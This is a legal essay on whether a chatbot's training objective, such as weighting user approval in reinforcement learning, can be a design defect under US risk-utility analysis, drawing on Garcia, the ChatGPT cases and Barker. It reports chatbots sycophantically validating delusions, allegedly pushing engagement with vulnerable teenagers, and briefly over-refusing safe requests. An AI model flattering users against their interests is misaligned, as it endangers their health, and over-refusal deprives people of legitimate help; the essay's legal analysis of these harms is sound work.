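# Can a training objective be a design defect under risk-utility analysis?

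## How chatbots are trained and what a design defect claim requires

Product liability is the part of tort law that lets people injured by a defective product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. A product has a design defect when a flaw in its design, shared by every unit, makes it not reasonably safe. Many American courts apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually by comparison with a safer alternative. Lawyers developed these ideas for cars, tools and appliances, and injured users and their families now invoke them against the makers of AI chatbots. These companies shape a chatbot's behaviour largely by training it towards an objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes the model to increase, together with the data and signals that define it. Whether such an objective can be a design defect is an open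 question.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot partly on users' ratings, so that answers people like become more common. A man tells the chatbot that his doctor is poisoning him with his heart tablets. The chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense and praises him for noticing. He stops taking the tablets and ends up in intensive care. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

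The man's lawyer has to identify a design that was defective, even though nobody at the company wrote an instruction to endorse delusions. The design might be the finished model, a file of numbers that no human can read, or the written instructions that the company places before every conversation. It might also be the decision, made months earlier, to reward answers for pleasing people.

### From raw text to a chatbot

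A language model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers write the function themselves in ordinary software. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) contrasts this with a modern model, whose behaviour depends on a vast array of numbers called parameters or weights. People set up a process that finds these numbers rather than setting each one themselves.

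The process begins with pre-training. Developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and sometimes take out dangerous knowledge. They also choose an architecture, the high-level structure that organises the model's parameters, which start out more or less random. A learning algorithm then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real next word, and adjusts the parameters so that the next prediction will be slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at little besides continuing text and can continue a conspiracy theory as fluently as a medical leaflet.

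People chose the text, the architecture, the goal of predicting the next word and when to stop training. The training process found the parameters, and with them the internal features (patterns in the data) that the model uses to make its predictions. Ramakrishnan describes the parameters as "discovered rather than designed". Dog breeding is roughly similar, in that a breeder chooses which dogs to mate and which puppies to keep but does not edit their genes directly.

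Everything after this point is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves towards users. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT, describes these as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. An example might show the model taking a frightened patient's fear seriously, declining to endorse the poisoning theory and urging him to ring another doctor before he stops any medicine. Developers decide which situations get examples and what counts as a good answer in each. They learn only by testing how far the training carries over to situations the examples don't cover.

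The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-rated answers become more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward signal, and there is normally more than one. OpenAI says its signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Some ratings come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Others come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human comparisons of answers to predict which one people would prefer.

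OpenAI itself says that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour that emerges from training. So developers choose what to rate and how much each rating counts, and training favours behaviour that rates well. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training can produce a chatbot that agrees with its users, even if no one at the company wanted that.

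Developers' choices are harder to separate from the results of training here than in pre-training, because a reward model is itself trained. Developers choose the raters, write their instructions and select the answers they compare. The resulting scoring rule is learned, and a developer may not know exactly what it favours. A lawyer who asks a company for "the training objective" will therefore get data, instructions to raters, several training signals, the weighting among them, and a record of when training stopped.

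Although no one writes a chatbot's parameters directly, people decide whether to release it. OpenAI makes that decision after running candidate models through automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and small trials with real users.

Two further layers do not change the model's parameters. One is the system prompt, a set of standing plain-language instructions that the developer writes and that businesses building on the model can often change. Developers can rewrite it in an evening, without retraining the model. Ramakrishnan treats it as the easy case for a design claim. If the prompt instructed the model to place great weight on pleasing the user, and the model then validated a psychotic delusion, the injury would trace back to words that somebody chose. But how the model responds to those words depends on parameters that training found and nobody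 chose.

The other layer consists of filters outside the model, often smaller models called classifiers, which check requests and answers and can block or limit a response. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes two systems with the same parameters. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners defending critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where its classifiers trigger, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Elsewhere it scores about as well as Mythos 5. A court that equated the design with the parameters would have to treat the two systems as one design, which seems wrong when they behave so differently on the same request. Developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure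 of one does less damage, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), an early legal analysis of these layers, treats the base model, learning from human feedback and processing at the time of use as separate design decisions with different consequences for liability. It covers defamation, wrongful death and speech that assists crime, and mostly leaves product liability aside. Its method of tracing harmful behaviour to a layer and then asking who decided what there also works reasonably well for product liability.

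### Three kinds of defect

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under pure strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability law combines the two approaches, and how it does so depends on the kind of defect.

Most product liability law is state law made by judges. Courts commonly refer to the Restatements, which are summaries of legal rules from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, but they are free not to adopt them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, describes the two that matter here. Section 402A of the second Restatement, from the mid-1960s, made commercial sellers liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products even where they had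 "exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted it. The product liability volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998, split defects into three categories, each with its own legal standard.

A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The standard example is one bad unit from a good production line. In a 2007 decision reprinted by CALI, the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial over a Ford pickup whose rear axle assembly came apart, because the trial judge had not told jurors to look for a departure from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that instruction, jurors might have blamed the truck's design without proof of a safer alternative, which Texas requires for a design claim.

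A claim that ChatGPT's sycophancy is a manufacturing defect would probably fail. A user could argue that OpenAI's published Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a sycophantic ChatGPT departs from its specification and the company is liable whatever care it took. On this theory, the user would not have to prove that a better training process existed. But every user of a given version gets the same parameters, and Ramakrishnan points out that courts generally reserve the term "manufacturing defect" for flaws in a particular product's construction, not flaws that run through a whole product line. A corrupted copy of the model on a single server would fit the term better.

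A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. For the man with the heart tablets, the missing warning might be a notice that the chatbot tends to agree with people. Such a notice would cost almost nothing, but it would probably do little for someone who is delusional.

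That leaves a design defect claim. Under the 1998 Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. (Some states instead apply a test based on what an ordinary consumer would expect.) The alternative must be something the company could have adopted, which helps identify what counts as the design. The company could have given users' ratings less influence, added more examples of gentle disagreement or rewritten the system prompt, but no engineer could have written a better set of parameters by hand. The claim therefore most naturally targets a choice that people made. Because the danger appears only in the resulting model, the man's lawyer will need evidence connecting that choice to the danger.

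None of the three categories makes a company liable for every injury involving its product. The teaching notes in Open Casebook stress that a plaintiff must still prove causation and damages, and that people can be hurt by products that work as they should. For example, if a driver crashes a car that has no defect into a shop, the manufacturer is not liable under any of the three categories.

### Why lawyers call design claims strict

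The "strict liability" label is mostly historical. Part of the early argument for strict liability concerned evidence. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court observed that injured people can seldom identify the cause of a defect because they can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process. Strict liability works well for a faulty bottle because jurors can compare the broken unit with the maker's own plan without having to decide whether the maker was careful.

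Courts cannot judge a design by comparing the product with its plan, because the plan itself is in dispute. They usually ask instead whether a safer version was feasible at acceptable cost, which is close to asking whether a careful company would have built the product this way. Ramakrishnan therefore describes the risk-utility test as quite close in content to negligence, although lawyers classify it as strict liability. In California, jurors in a negligence case decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. In a risk-utility case, they consider the gravity and likelihood of the harm, along with the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. The two inquiries overlap so much that a California appeals court held in 1998 that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing its Blazer while also finding the Blazer's design free of defects.

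Jurors still examine the finished product in a design claim, whereas in a negligence claim they examine what the company did, including how much it tested, what its staff knew and how closely it watched the product in use. This difference can be large for chatbots. A company might pick a sensible objective and write an unobjectionable system prompt, then test so little that it misses a dangerous habit in the model. Ramakrishnan thinks it is confusing to call that failure a design choice. A company could also, at least in principle, test conscientiously and still sell a chatbot whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

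### Three training choices

The design choice at issue in the heart tablets example is the use of preference-based rewards. Training on what people like gives a developer useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down from its users usually means something went wrong. Removing the signal would lose that information, so the plausible alternatives are more likely to involve giving it less weight or balancing it against signals that penalise false reassurance.

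A refusal threshold is the level of apparent risk at which a model declines, redirects or limits its answer. Developers can set it through fine-tuning examples, safety rewards and filters. A model that declines only when the danger is obvious may keep discussing poisoned tablets with a man who needs a doctor. Declining at the slightest sign of danger leads to over-refusal, where the model rejects requests that were safe to answer, such as a nurse's routine question about doses. The threshold also affects people who don't use the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training a model so that bad actors cannot use it to cause a pandemic, which unavoidably limits its use in legitimate biological research.

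Persona tuning means training or instructing a model to show stable traits such as warmth, humour or intimacy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) says the company "designed ChatGPT's default personality" to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and concedes that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. The word "designed" may help a plaintiff, but it does not establish whether the personality came from the system prompt or from training. If the warmth comes from a line in the system prompt, the safer alternative may simply be a different line. If it comes from training, someone would have to show what a differently trained model would have said to the man with the tablets.

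## Is the model a product, and is its training part of the design?

The lawyer for the man with the heart tablets has to answer two possible objections before arguing about what a differently trained chatbot would have told him. The company can object that a chatbot is a service, in which case product liability law does not apply and the man has to prove negligence. It can also object that nobody designed the behaviour that hurt him. Trial judges have begun to answer the first objection, mostly in social media cases. Law professors have done much of the arguing about design.

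Whether a model counts as a product can determine who bears the burden of proof. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in his injury wins a risk-utility claim unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence claim, the burden stays with the plaintiff.

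### Products, services and chatbots

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey explains that courts separated products from services partly because they were wary of holding physicians, accountants and architects strictly liable. They left services to the law of negligence. She quotes a California court that defined a product as a physical article that results from manufacturing and reaches a consumer, and a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance". A chatbot fits neither definition, because its user receives no physical article and no human acts when it answers.

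The best-known decision on chatbots is Garcia v. Character Technologies, from a federal trial court in Florida. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide. He had been using Character A.I., an app for conversations with AI-generated characters, for less than a year. His mother sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google for strict product liability and negligence, among other claims. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, an account of the case by the law firm Winston & Strawn, she alleged that her son became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined as a result. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service. In May 2025 the judge let the product liability claims go ahead.

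The judge limited that ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the key passage, which treats Character A.I. as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Courts do not usually count ideas as products. If the binding of a first-aid manual cuts a reader's hand, the manual is a defective product, but bad advice in it generally is not a product defect. In Garcia, the judge reasoned that the boy's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app, so the ruling covered the mother's claims.

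Garcia is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the mother's factual allegations were true, and the mother had not yet proved any defect. The court refused in July 2025 to clear the way for an early appeal, and the case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. The Mondaq article describes the product question as still open after the ruling, while Ramakrishnan says the judge held that such chatbots are products. Both readings are defensible because the judge decided the point for one plaintiff's claims and at the earliest stage of the case.

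Judges in the social media litigation had already split over a similar question in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that social media platforms harmed young people's mental health. In federal court in northern California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each challenged function separately, rather than classifying whole platforms, and found that some functions were products. In the parallel state proceedings, *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court held that the platforms were not products under California law, but allowed negligence claims to continue. Ramakrishnan compares the two rulings and also cites a Missouri appeals court that held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

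The federal approach is promising for a plaintiff who wants to challenge a chatbot's training, but it fits imperfectly because a training objective is not a function of the app. Users never see the objective, whereas they can see a memory feature or a parental control and perhaps switch it off. The plaintiff's lawyer would probably have to name the chatbot's tendency to agree with people as the defective function and present the training objective as its cause.

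The trials that followed have not settled the matter. *Built to Blame*, an analysis by another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, reports that a jury has applied product liability logic to the design of an algorithm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in September 2026 teenagers and social media companies were arguing in California state court over the evidence for another round of bellwether trials, in which a few representative cases go first. But jurors apply the law the judge gives them. If the claim is for negligence, as Judge Kuhl's ruling allowed, a verdict for the plaintiff can show that ordinary people are willing to fault an algorithm's design, but it does not make the platform a product.

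Sharkey wants courts to stop relying on tangibility when deciding what counts as a product. She points out that judges in the early twentieth century extended liability because cars exposed people to new dangers on a new scale, and allowed a driver to sue a manufacturer he had never dealt with. She argues that AI should be treated as a product because it can also cause harm on a massive scale, and that courts should let a claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave and widespread harm. The scale of harm is a good reason to want liability, but it is a weak test for whether something is a product, because a careless hospital chain can also cause grave and widespread harm and medical care is still a service.

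Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, says judges increasingly ask whether an alleged defect resembles the choices that product law already evaluates, such as defaults, warnings, safeguards and alternative designs. On that approach much depends on how the plaintiff describes the wrong, so courts could plausibly treat the same chatbot as a product in one case and a service in another. Some plaintiffs prefer to call it a service. In March 2026 Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in Illinois over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to Epstein Becker Green, the insurer accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence and treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services.

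Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution, and OpenAI does not hand anyone a copy of ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan notes that some states have extended the law to leases, which let customers use a thing without owning it. The 1998 Restatement also covers companies that give a product away to promote other business. So remote access and free accounts probably do not defeat a claim. OpenAI could still reply that a rented car leaves the rental lot, whereas ChatGPT stays on the company's servers. A model that a company uses only internally would fall outside product liability because the company has not distributed it.

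Garcia concerned an app, and many businesses build their apps on a model that another company trained. Sharkey argues that the developer of such a model can be liable as the supplier of a defective component. This would matter for claims about training, because the app's seller may have had no say in what the developer rewarded.

### Did anyone design the behaviour?

If the court agrees that the chatbot is a product, the man's lawyer still has to point to a design, and Ramakrishnan doubts that this is always possible. He accepts a system prompt as design, but developers discover a model's parameters through pre-training, and these parameters can carry a dangerous tendency that the developer's tests missed. In such a case, a judge who asks jurors to weigh the cost of "an alternative design" may well confuse them, since the real complaint is that the company did too little testing.

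Ramakrishnan quotes a similar objection from the law professor Bryan Choi. Choi fears that courts using a product framework will examine the AI system as a discrete object while "minimizing the human processes behind" its development, so jurors might spend far more time on the chatbot than on what its developers did.

Sharkey answers this in an earlier article, which Ramakrishnan also quotes. She argues that plaintiffs can support a product claim with the choices developers make, from "identifying hyperparameters to cleaning training data to testing models". (Hyperparameters are settings engineers choose for training, such as how far each step may adjust the model's parameters.) Ramakrishnan calls her point "true enough", but he worries that a product claim will sometimes distort how much weight jurors give to these choices.

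A training objective that engineers wrote down is a harder case for Ramakrishnan than pre-training. In an invented example, engineers score each answer by giving equal weight to a rating of its medical soundness and a prediction of how much the user will like it. The chatbot could tell the man with the tablets that his suspicion makes sense, or that he should ring another doctor before he stops taking anything.

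| Answer | Soundness | Approval | Score at 50/50 | Score at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that the tablets are poison | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Urge him to ring another doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With equal weighting, the agreeable answer scores higher, and training makes it more likely. If the engineers give soundness 70% of the weight and approval 30%, the other answer scores higher. Real objectives combine more signals over a vast number of answers, so a higher score here would not guarantee that the finished chatbot gives this man that answer. But someone chose the 50/50 split and could have chosen a different one.

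Ramakrishnan's argument about discovery applies to the finished model's parameters and partly to the approval scores, because a trained reward model produces those scores. It does not apply to the weighting, so a plaintiff who attacks the weighting has a stronger argument than one who attacks a quirk of the reward model that nobody knew about.

Choi's objection also loses some of its force here. The weighting is a human decision, and a court can examine it in a design claim by comparing it with a different weighting. The reasons for the decision are harder to fit into such a claim. If an engineer warned that the approval signal was too strong and a manager overruled her, her warning would help prove negligence, but it would mainly show a jury comparing two designs that the company knew of an alternative.

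Sharkey's list includes things that play different roles. Changing a hyperparameter or cleaning the data changes the model, but testing changes it only if somebody acts on the results. A training objective belongs with the data and hyperparameters, where her position is most persuasive. She is less persuasive on testing, where Ramakrishnan seems right that the complaint is about the company's conduct.

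A stronger argument for the defendant is that the objective never reaches the customer. The chatbot runs without its reward model, much as a car runs without the factory that built it. On this view, the objective is a manufacturing tool and the design is only what ships. But makers often give a product its properties through a process they specify. Suppose a company toughens windscreens in a furnace and sets the heating time too short. The furnace stays in the factory, but every windscreen made to the company's instructions is brittle. An injured driver could sensibly propose a longer heating time as the safer design. A training objective also shapes the product's properties, though the effects of a reward on a language model are much harder to predict than the effects of heat on glass.

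It also doesn't help the company much that it never wanted a sycophantic chatbot, because design claims are usually about unwanted dangers that arise from features somebody chose. An engineer who places a fuel tank behind a car's rear axle, for example, chooses the tank's position but doesn't want a fire.

The opacity of AI models is a more serious difficulty. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that AI may not fit the usual design analysis, because no specific piece of programming produces a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model picks one word over another. Although this makes a single sentence hard to explain, an expert can still train two models on different objectives and count how often each endorses a delusion. Whether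 that comparison proves anything about the injured man is a question of evidence and should not decide whether an objective counts as design.

Ramakrishnan looked for an AI company that had answered a suit over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The companies instead say that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI has good reason to avoid the unpredictability argument, since a company that says it could not control its chatbot invites the question of why it released the chatbot to the public.

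All this suggests that a written, weighted objective is part of the design, at least where the plaintiff can say how it should have been different. The argument is weaker for preferences that a reward model learned without anyone noticing, and weakest for tests that the company failed to run.

### Why plaintiffs attack the training and not the words

The chatbot told the man that his suspicion made sense, and that statement caused the harm. But a claim based on the statement faces two defences that American law reserves for speech and publishing, which gives his lawyer a reason to focus on the training objective instead.

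One defence is the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments and courts to penalise speech. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, according to the National Law Review, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Other companies could therefore still raise the defence, and Character Technologies might have been able to raise it again on a fuller record.

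The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars civil claims against online services for publishing third-party content. Social media companies have used it successfully against claims about what their users post, and the National Law Review expects AI companies to try it. It suits a chatbot less well, because the company's own model composes the replies, as OpenAI's does when ChatGPT endorses a man's theory about his tablets. OpenAI could respond that the model learned from other people's text and was answering the user's own prompt, but that would be a very broad reading of "third-party content".

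A plaintiff can get around both defences by pleading a training choice. He can say that he is suing over something the company did before any conversation began, and that his complaint would be the same whatever the topic. An objective that gives too much weight to approval would favour agreement about poisoned tablets, a bad poem or a doomed business plan. His claim is therefore closer to the claims about app defects that Garcia allowed than to the claims about ideas that it excluded.

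In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California blamed a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate human empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. Only some of these features come from training. Memory and availability are decisions about ordinary software and how the company runs its service. Sycophancy and the imitation of empathy could come from post-training, the system prompt, or both, and the plaintiffs will have to find out which.

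A company can still argue that choosing which answers to reward is a form of speech, because it is a decision about what a chatbot will say. OpenAI could compare that choice to a newspaper editor's judgement. A case that joined the California litigation in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate design from speech. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing over the suicide of his 15-year-old son Mathias. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book on Marcus Aurelius, and that it produced "dark philosophical statements" designed to deepen his engagement. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

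Stoic philosophy is a set of ideas, and a bookshop that sold the boy the same ideas would face no product claim. The father's case therefore depends on his allegation about engagement. If his lawyers can show that OpenAI rewarded whatever kept people talking, the philosophy becomes an example of what the design produced. Without that evidence, the claim looks much more like a complaint about ideas. Plaintiffs who plead training choices avoid some of the problems of suing over speech, but they must prove how a training choice affected one conversation.

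### Where the OpenAI cases stand

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over his suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their claims in Raine v. OpenAI include strict product liability, and that they argue ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Their allegations about self-harm instructions mainly concern when the model should have refused. In its November 2025 answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said that it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam already had a mental illness.

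More families sued that autumn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the case of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, whose parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In November 2025 two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the California courts to assign such cases to one judge. They warned that few appellate decisions addressed harm from chatbots and that separate judges might contradict one another.

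OpenAI supported the request. The Raine family and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court granted it for twelve cases, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The judge also halted further challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings until a trial judge took over, so the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service had to wait. The title does not settle that argument, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

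Judge Ethan Schulman, who is now overseeing the ChatGPT cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers on 4 August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and Focal News still described the choice between product and service as a central question. Judge Kuhl's ruling on social media will be an obvious authority for OpenAI, but it came from another trial court and does not bind Judge Schulman. He could follow it, adopt the federal approach of going function by function, or decide that a chatbot differs from a platform full of other people's posts.

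Whether the model is a product may matter even before a case is decided. Chambers observes that defendants who eventually win on a point of law can first have to hand over records of their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. Such disclosure could be decisive for claims about training, because the reward signals, their weighting and the reasons for them are mostly in OpenAI's files.

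A federal court may reach the same questions separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a warrior with a divine purpose. About three weeks later, other lawyers filed Lyons v. OpenAI in federal court for Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. They allege that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

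OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons under the Colorado River doctrine, which in unusual circumstances lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case. He refused in April 2026 because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective. Two courts could therefore hear evidence about the same model and the same deaths and reach different conclusions. Unlike the Raine family's case, the claim by the mother's estate also involves harm to a bystander, because ChatGPT allegedly harmed her through someone else's conversations. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict product liability claims since 1969.

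OpenAI is defending a suit in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A judge could accept those arguments without considering the model's design.

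On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the eight states rely on their consumer protection laws. They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety it did not deliver, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states challenge some of the same training choices as the families in San Francisco, but a deception claim does not require ChatGPT to be a product. A state can win such a claim by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, even if nobody knew a better way to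 train it.

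## Which version of the risk-utility test applies

Suppose a court accepts that the chatbot is a product and that the weighting of its rewards is part of its design. The lawyer for the man with the heart tablets then has to show that weighting medical soundness and user approval equally was a worse choice than an alternative available to the company. American states broadly agree on what jurors should compare, but they disagree about who must supply the evidence, and that can decide a case about training.

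### The comparison as an inequality

The comparison comes from negligence law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Twerski and Henderson (2009), the lead drafters of the 1998 Restatement, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* how this idea entered product law. They set out to state Hand's formula in plain words, with an alternative design as the precaution. They left the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability and might have rejected the whole project.

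For a design that every unit shares, the formula says that an omitted alternative was reasonable if

N(p₀ − p₁)L > C + B

- N is the number of times people use the product over the period in question.
- p₀ is the chance of harm per use under the design the company chose.
- p₁ is the chance of harm per use under the alternative.
- L is the average loss, in money, each time the harm occurs.
- C is the added cost of the alternative, such as new training data and another training run.
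- B is the benefit that users lose because the alternative serves them less well.

The left side is the harm that the alternative would have prevented, and the right side is what people would have given up to prevent it. Suppose the alternative gives medical soundness 70% of the weight instead of half. Then p₀ − p₁ is the part of the danger due to the equal split. If the reweighted chatbot would have endorsed delusions just as often, p₀ − p₁ is zero and the claim fails, regardless of how badly the man was hurt.

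The alternative's dangers belong in p₁. Twerski and Henderson discuss an Illinois case, Mikolajczyk v. Ford, in which a drunk driver hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed. The Escort driver's seat gave way, and he died of head injuries. Ford argued that a yielding seat was safer overall because a rigid one would hurt more people in milder collisions, which are far more common. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial so that jurors could weigh this. A chatbot maker could similarly argue that a model which contradicts its users more often will drive some frightened people away from good advice. Where the harms differ in kind, each needs its own term on the left side.

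Dividing both sides by N shows where the argument over a popular chatbot is likely to be:

(p₀ − p₁)L > C/N + B/N

Retraining is mostly a one-off expense, so C/N becomes tiny when hundreds of millions of people use the model. B/N does not shrink, because every user gets the less agreeable chatbot. The company's best defence will therefore usually be that the safer model would have been worse to use, not that it would have been expensive to make.

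The inequality is a good way to see what each side has to prove, though judges don't give jurors an equation. Some of its quantities, such as the value of comfort to a lonely person, are also hard to express in money.

### Who has to prove it

Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, which covers design defects, requires the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Several designs of the same product can be reasonably safe, so a company is not liable merely because someone can describe a slightly better one.

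Courts can be strict about this proof. In a ladder case under Texas law, a federal appeals court overturned a jury verdict because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks of his own proposal. In a West Virginia case, a customer burned by Hardee's coffee offered an expert to testify that 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit was unreasonably hot. The expert had not weighed the safety of cooler coffee against the pleasure drinkers would lose, and an appeals court agreed that he should not testify. In the inequality's terms, he had evidence about p₀ but none about B. An expert who counts how often a chatbot endorses delusions, but never asks what users would lose from a blunter chatbot, could fail for the same reason.

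The official comments to the Restatement relax the rule a little. A plaintiff doesn't need an expert when a safer design is obvious, as with a soft toy whose hard buttons can come off and choke a child. A product already on the market can also serve as the alternative if it does much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost. This could help a plaintiff who can't train a less sycophantic model but can point to a rival's.

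In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California put the burden on the manufacturer. Ray Barker was a stand-in operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, he jumped off the loader and a falling piece hit him. His expert said the loader needed outriggers, side arms that would steady it. The defence replied that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane, and that Barker should not have been using it on such steep ground. The jury found for the defendants, but the court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors that a defective design must be "unreasonably dangerous", which the court thought too restrictive.

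The court then set out two ways to prove a design defect. The first depends on what ordinary consumers expect. Under the second, a plaintiff who proves that the design caused his injury wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put that burden on the manufacturer because the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". This reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot than to the loader in Barker. Barker's expert could see that the loader had no outriggers, but nobody can tell from a finished chatbot how its reward signal was weighted.

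Barker is the source of the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, number 1204. It lists five factors for jurors to weigh:

- the gravity of the potential harm from using the product
- the likelihood that this harm would occur
- the feasibility of a safer alternative design at the time of manufacture
- the cost of an alternative design
- the disadvantages of an alternative design

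The judge can add other relevant factors. The July 2026 supplement to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) revised none of the product liability instructions, so a jury in the consolidated ChatGPT cases would probably hear these factors.

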